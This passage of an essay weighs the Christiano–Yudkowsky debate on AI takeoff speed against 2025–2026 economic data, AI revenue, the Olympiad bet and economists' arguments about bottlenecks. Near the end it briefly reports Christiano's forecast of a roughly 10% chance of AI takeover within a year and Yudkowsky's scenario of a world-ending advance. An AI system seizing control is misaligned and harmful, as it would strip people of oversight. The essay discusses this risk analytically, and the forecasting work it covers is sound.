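Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Christiano replied in the comments that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times over the 6,000 years before 1000, whereas the usual estimates of the actual increase are closer to 50 times. He compared the example to a modern American economy that doubles in 15 years and then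 in seven, with observers admitting only at the end that something has changed. He said this scenario would not surprise him, and he wasn't sure that he and Kokotajlo really disagreed. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his case less than he had thought.

Christiano later told him that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so he thought companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful, but they did not change his position much.

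## What have the economy, AI investment and the forecasts shown by December 2026?

World economic growth has not sped up. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, the Associated Press reported in October. That would raise output by about 10% over three years, whereas a slow takeoff requires output to double in four years. For the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, the IMF forecasts growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

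The global growth figure combines the opposing effects of a war and an AI boom. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) finds that AI demand helps the countries that supply the technology, while the war hurts those that import energy. Growth has also become more concentrated. According to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), 32 countries now account for 95% of growth, compared with 54 in April. AI already affects growth, but mainly because companies are buying chips and building data centres. The output of the finished systems is much harder to find in the statistics.

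The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* follows 12 American indicators that ought to move if AI were transforming the economy. In July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Six of the 12 indicators looked normal, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (growth in the last is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain). Four gave mild evidence of transformation, among them real interest rates and electricity generation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence. Both were rising long before modern AI, but the lab compares today's values with the trend's level in 2010, so it counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence.

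### Why AI barely shows in GDP

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, estimates how much AI the United States produces, starting from the electricity that data centres use and the rental price of AI chips. It estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute.

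They then adjusted for quality. The price of AI output at a given level of performance falls by about 94% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. Since spending also grows 2.4-fold a year, the volume of AI output sold or given away grows about 39-fold a year.

Little of this shows up in GDP. Statistical agencies rarely adjust for quality so aggressively, and even a price fall of 20–30% a year is an outlier in their data. Most AI output is also an input to other businesses, so it is counted only as part of the value of what they sell, and free chatbots are not counted at all. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, American growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. Even that would have brought growth in 2025 to only about 6%, below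 the 9% a year needed for GDP to double in eight years, so mismeasurement cannot be hiding a takeoff.

They do not claim it distorts the headline figures much today, but they think this could change abruptly. Each AI system now competes mainly with last year's, which drives the price down. Once AI can replace workers, buyers will compare its price with human wages. Prices may then stop falling so fast, and growth in AI capacity could start to show up in GDP. Measured output could therefore jump even if capability improved smoothly.

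### How fast AI revenue is growing

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to its November 2026 securities filing. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. But 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold a year, and in Christiano's simple model, which adds human output and AI output, AI growth much above threefold a year gives a fast takeoff.

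A single company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so the whole sector's growth matters more. Korinek and McKelvey put American revenue from AI services at $164 billion in 2025, up about 2.4-fold in a year, which falls on the slow side of the line. They estimated this from the computing used to run AI, assuming a 50% markup, rather than by adding up companies' sales. The figure therefore includes the imputed value of free use and probably exceeds what customers paid.

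World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If AI revenue started at $164 billion and tripled every year, it would reach that level after six years, in 2031. It would take seven and a half years if revenue grew 2.4-fold a year, and a little over four at Anthropic's latest pace.

AI revenue could match world output without AI producing everything, because GDP counts only value added, or what each business adds to the inputs it buys. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and sells $5 million of advice, the two businesses' revenue totals $6 million, but the advice is still worth $5 million. Anthropic pays much of its revenue to the companies that supply its computing. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so its value added was roughly its payroll and depreciation minus that loss. AI revenue can also replace other revenue, as when a company cancels a software subscription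 to pay for an AI one.

### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard, and asked to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. They never settled on a bet, partly because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. In February 2022 Christiano proposed more exact terms in a comment on his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would collect once there was clearly no time left for four such years, for example if growth jumped from under 10% to 50% in a single year. Christiano admitted that paying out only just before the end was unsatisfying.

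No year since has come near 10% growth, but the bet is still open, with 18 years to go. Christiano could also win it without a slow takeoff, since four years of 10% growth would multiply output by only 1.46, short of the doubling his definition requires.

Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI by the time it was automating its own research, and probably trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected bureaucracy to block most of the profits. Investment is clearly moving toward Christiano's prediction. At the growth rate that Korinek and McKelvey estimate, American spending on AI computing alone would pass $1 trillion in 2027, and Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its filing. Revenue is still well short of trillions. Yudkowsky did say that if he had to bet on a jump in income,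 he would pick a relatively unregulated product such as Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The success of AI coding tools therefore fits his view better than a boom in housing or medicine would.

Christiano guessed that Codex's revenue might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. At that rate, $10 million in 2021 would grow to $320 million in 2026. If coding made up even a fiftieth of Anthropic's revenue, the company would have earned more than $320 million from coding in a single quarter. Christiano was right that coding assistants would keep getting more valuable, but he seems to have badly underestimated the pace, and faster growth makes a slow takeoff less likely in his own model.

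Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where the decisive technology would come from. In a later conversation in 2021, they discussed EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from unusually little play. Christiano agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from a mainstream line of research, with far more funding than language models had in 2021. He said that a big AI application built on a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. So far he has been right, because the leading systems of 2026 are descendants of those language models and are central to the investment boom. Yudkowsky had allowed that the technology might come from a heavily funded field, though he found that harder to imagine, and an unusual prototype could still make the final advance.

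Christiano did worse on Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. He said it sold them at about ten times their cost, expected competitors such as Google to erode that markup, and predicted that Nvidia's shares would lag those of other AI-exposed companies. He had already lost the same bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and his other semiconductor shares rose 50%. Nvidia was worth a little over half a trillion dollars when he spoke, and Fortune called it a $5 trillion company in a 2026 headline. The prediction almost certainly failed, since the other companies' shares would have had to rise about ninefold just to keep up. Yudkowsky made no prediction of his own, but he remarked that a lasting lead of this size didn't seem to fit Christiano's picture, in which competitors quickly close such gaps.

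### The Olympiad bet

The only clear-cut bet Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on was whether an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would win gold, within the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a contest for school students, and about 8% of competitors win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as 16%.

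Yudkowsky won. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Gemini and OpenAI's model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). Google's system had scored 28 the year before, with more time. Like Christiano, traders on prediction markets had thought gold unlikely in 2025.

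Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, the result is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If the bet perfectly reflected the two views and were the only evidence, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's twice as much as Christiano's. Christiano thought the bet was an imperfect test, because it mostly measured his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He argued that few people had invested in theorem proving, so a surprise there is weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, and that the field matters too little economically to show much about investment before a takeoff. Even so, he said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, though by less if the AI failed the hardest problem, and both systems failed it.

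Yudkowsky pointed out that he and Christiano agreed on this bet only after he had named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy. The Olympiad result has no bearing on whether that doubling will happen.

### Could capabilities explode while growth stays modest?

Some economists expect AI to become extraordinarily capable without the economy following either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's forecast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that the explosion in capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. Growth of 4.7% would still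 double income in 15 years.

They agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. Normally, each extra machine adds less than the last, because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can do the people's jobs too, that limit goes away, and output can grow as fast as firms can build more machines. In practice, they argue, this requires five things to hold at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
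- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, and don't shift to things that need human contact or scarce materials.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. A four-year doubling of world output needs growth of about 19% a year, so they would very probably lose that bet if a slow takeoff came before then.

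The economist Charles Jones discusses the second condition in an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which the journal's managing editor summarises in Conversable Economist (2026). Jones compares the economy to the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because a brittle rubber seal failed, although the rest of it worked. Production has many such weak links, so greatly improving one part does little for the whole. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and making it free would not transform the other 98%. Computing power has improved about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

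In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. A standard weak-links formula gives the same number. If AI makes a share s of all inputs unlimited, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/4).

When s is one half, this comes to 1.19, and output doesn't double until s reaches 15/16. The result depends heavily on the exponent, which reflects how poorly inputs substitute for each other. With an exponent of −1, where inputs are still poor substitutes, automating the same half of the economy doubles output. If that happened within four years, it would be the doubling that Christiano predicted.

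The 19% is also a one-off gain that excludes anything the automated scientists and engineers later invent, including robots for the other half of the work. Korinek and McKelvey add that computers and the internet depended on people using them, so human time and attention limited their effect. AI might remove that limit. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for the next few years, while people still do most physical work and make most decisions. Those years matter most for the dispute if decisive AI is close. His argument gives a reason GDP might stay on trend, as Yudkowsky predicts, even without heavy regulation or a sudden jump in AI.

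### Christiano's forecast for 2027

Christiano now thinks superintelligence may be very close. In November, soon after joining OpenAI's board, he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of it within a year if development does not slow. He also put the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers press on at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on his main short-term worry, which is that AI is automating its own development and so rapidly increasing the amount and quality of labour going into AI research.

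That leaves almost no room for a four-year doubling first. One that ended in November 2027 would have had to begin in November 2023. Output has grown by only about 10% since then, so it would need to grow by more than 80% in the final year. If superintelligence arrived on this schedule and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition. (This is an inference from the definition, not part of his forecast.)

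Superintelligence might not double output that quickly. Bottlenecks could hold growth to 20–40% a year at first, as in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios. The takeoff would then count as slow even though the economy sped up only after superintelligence arrived.

His revenue test is inconclusive on this timetable. If American AI services keep growing 2.4-fold a year, their revenue in 2027 will be just under $1 trillion, far short of the tens of trillions that he thought would make a slow takeoff very likely.

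In 2021, Yudkowsky described a future much like this one, in which things "feel crazy in the AI field" and the world ends less than four years later, well before its output has doubled. Christiano replied that they would have to be careful about what "crazy" meant, and gave the example of Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky agreed that such spending could well raise world GDP by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. An increase of $500 billion would be only about 0.4% of today's world output.
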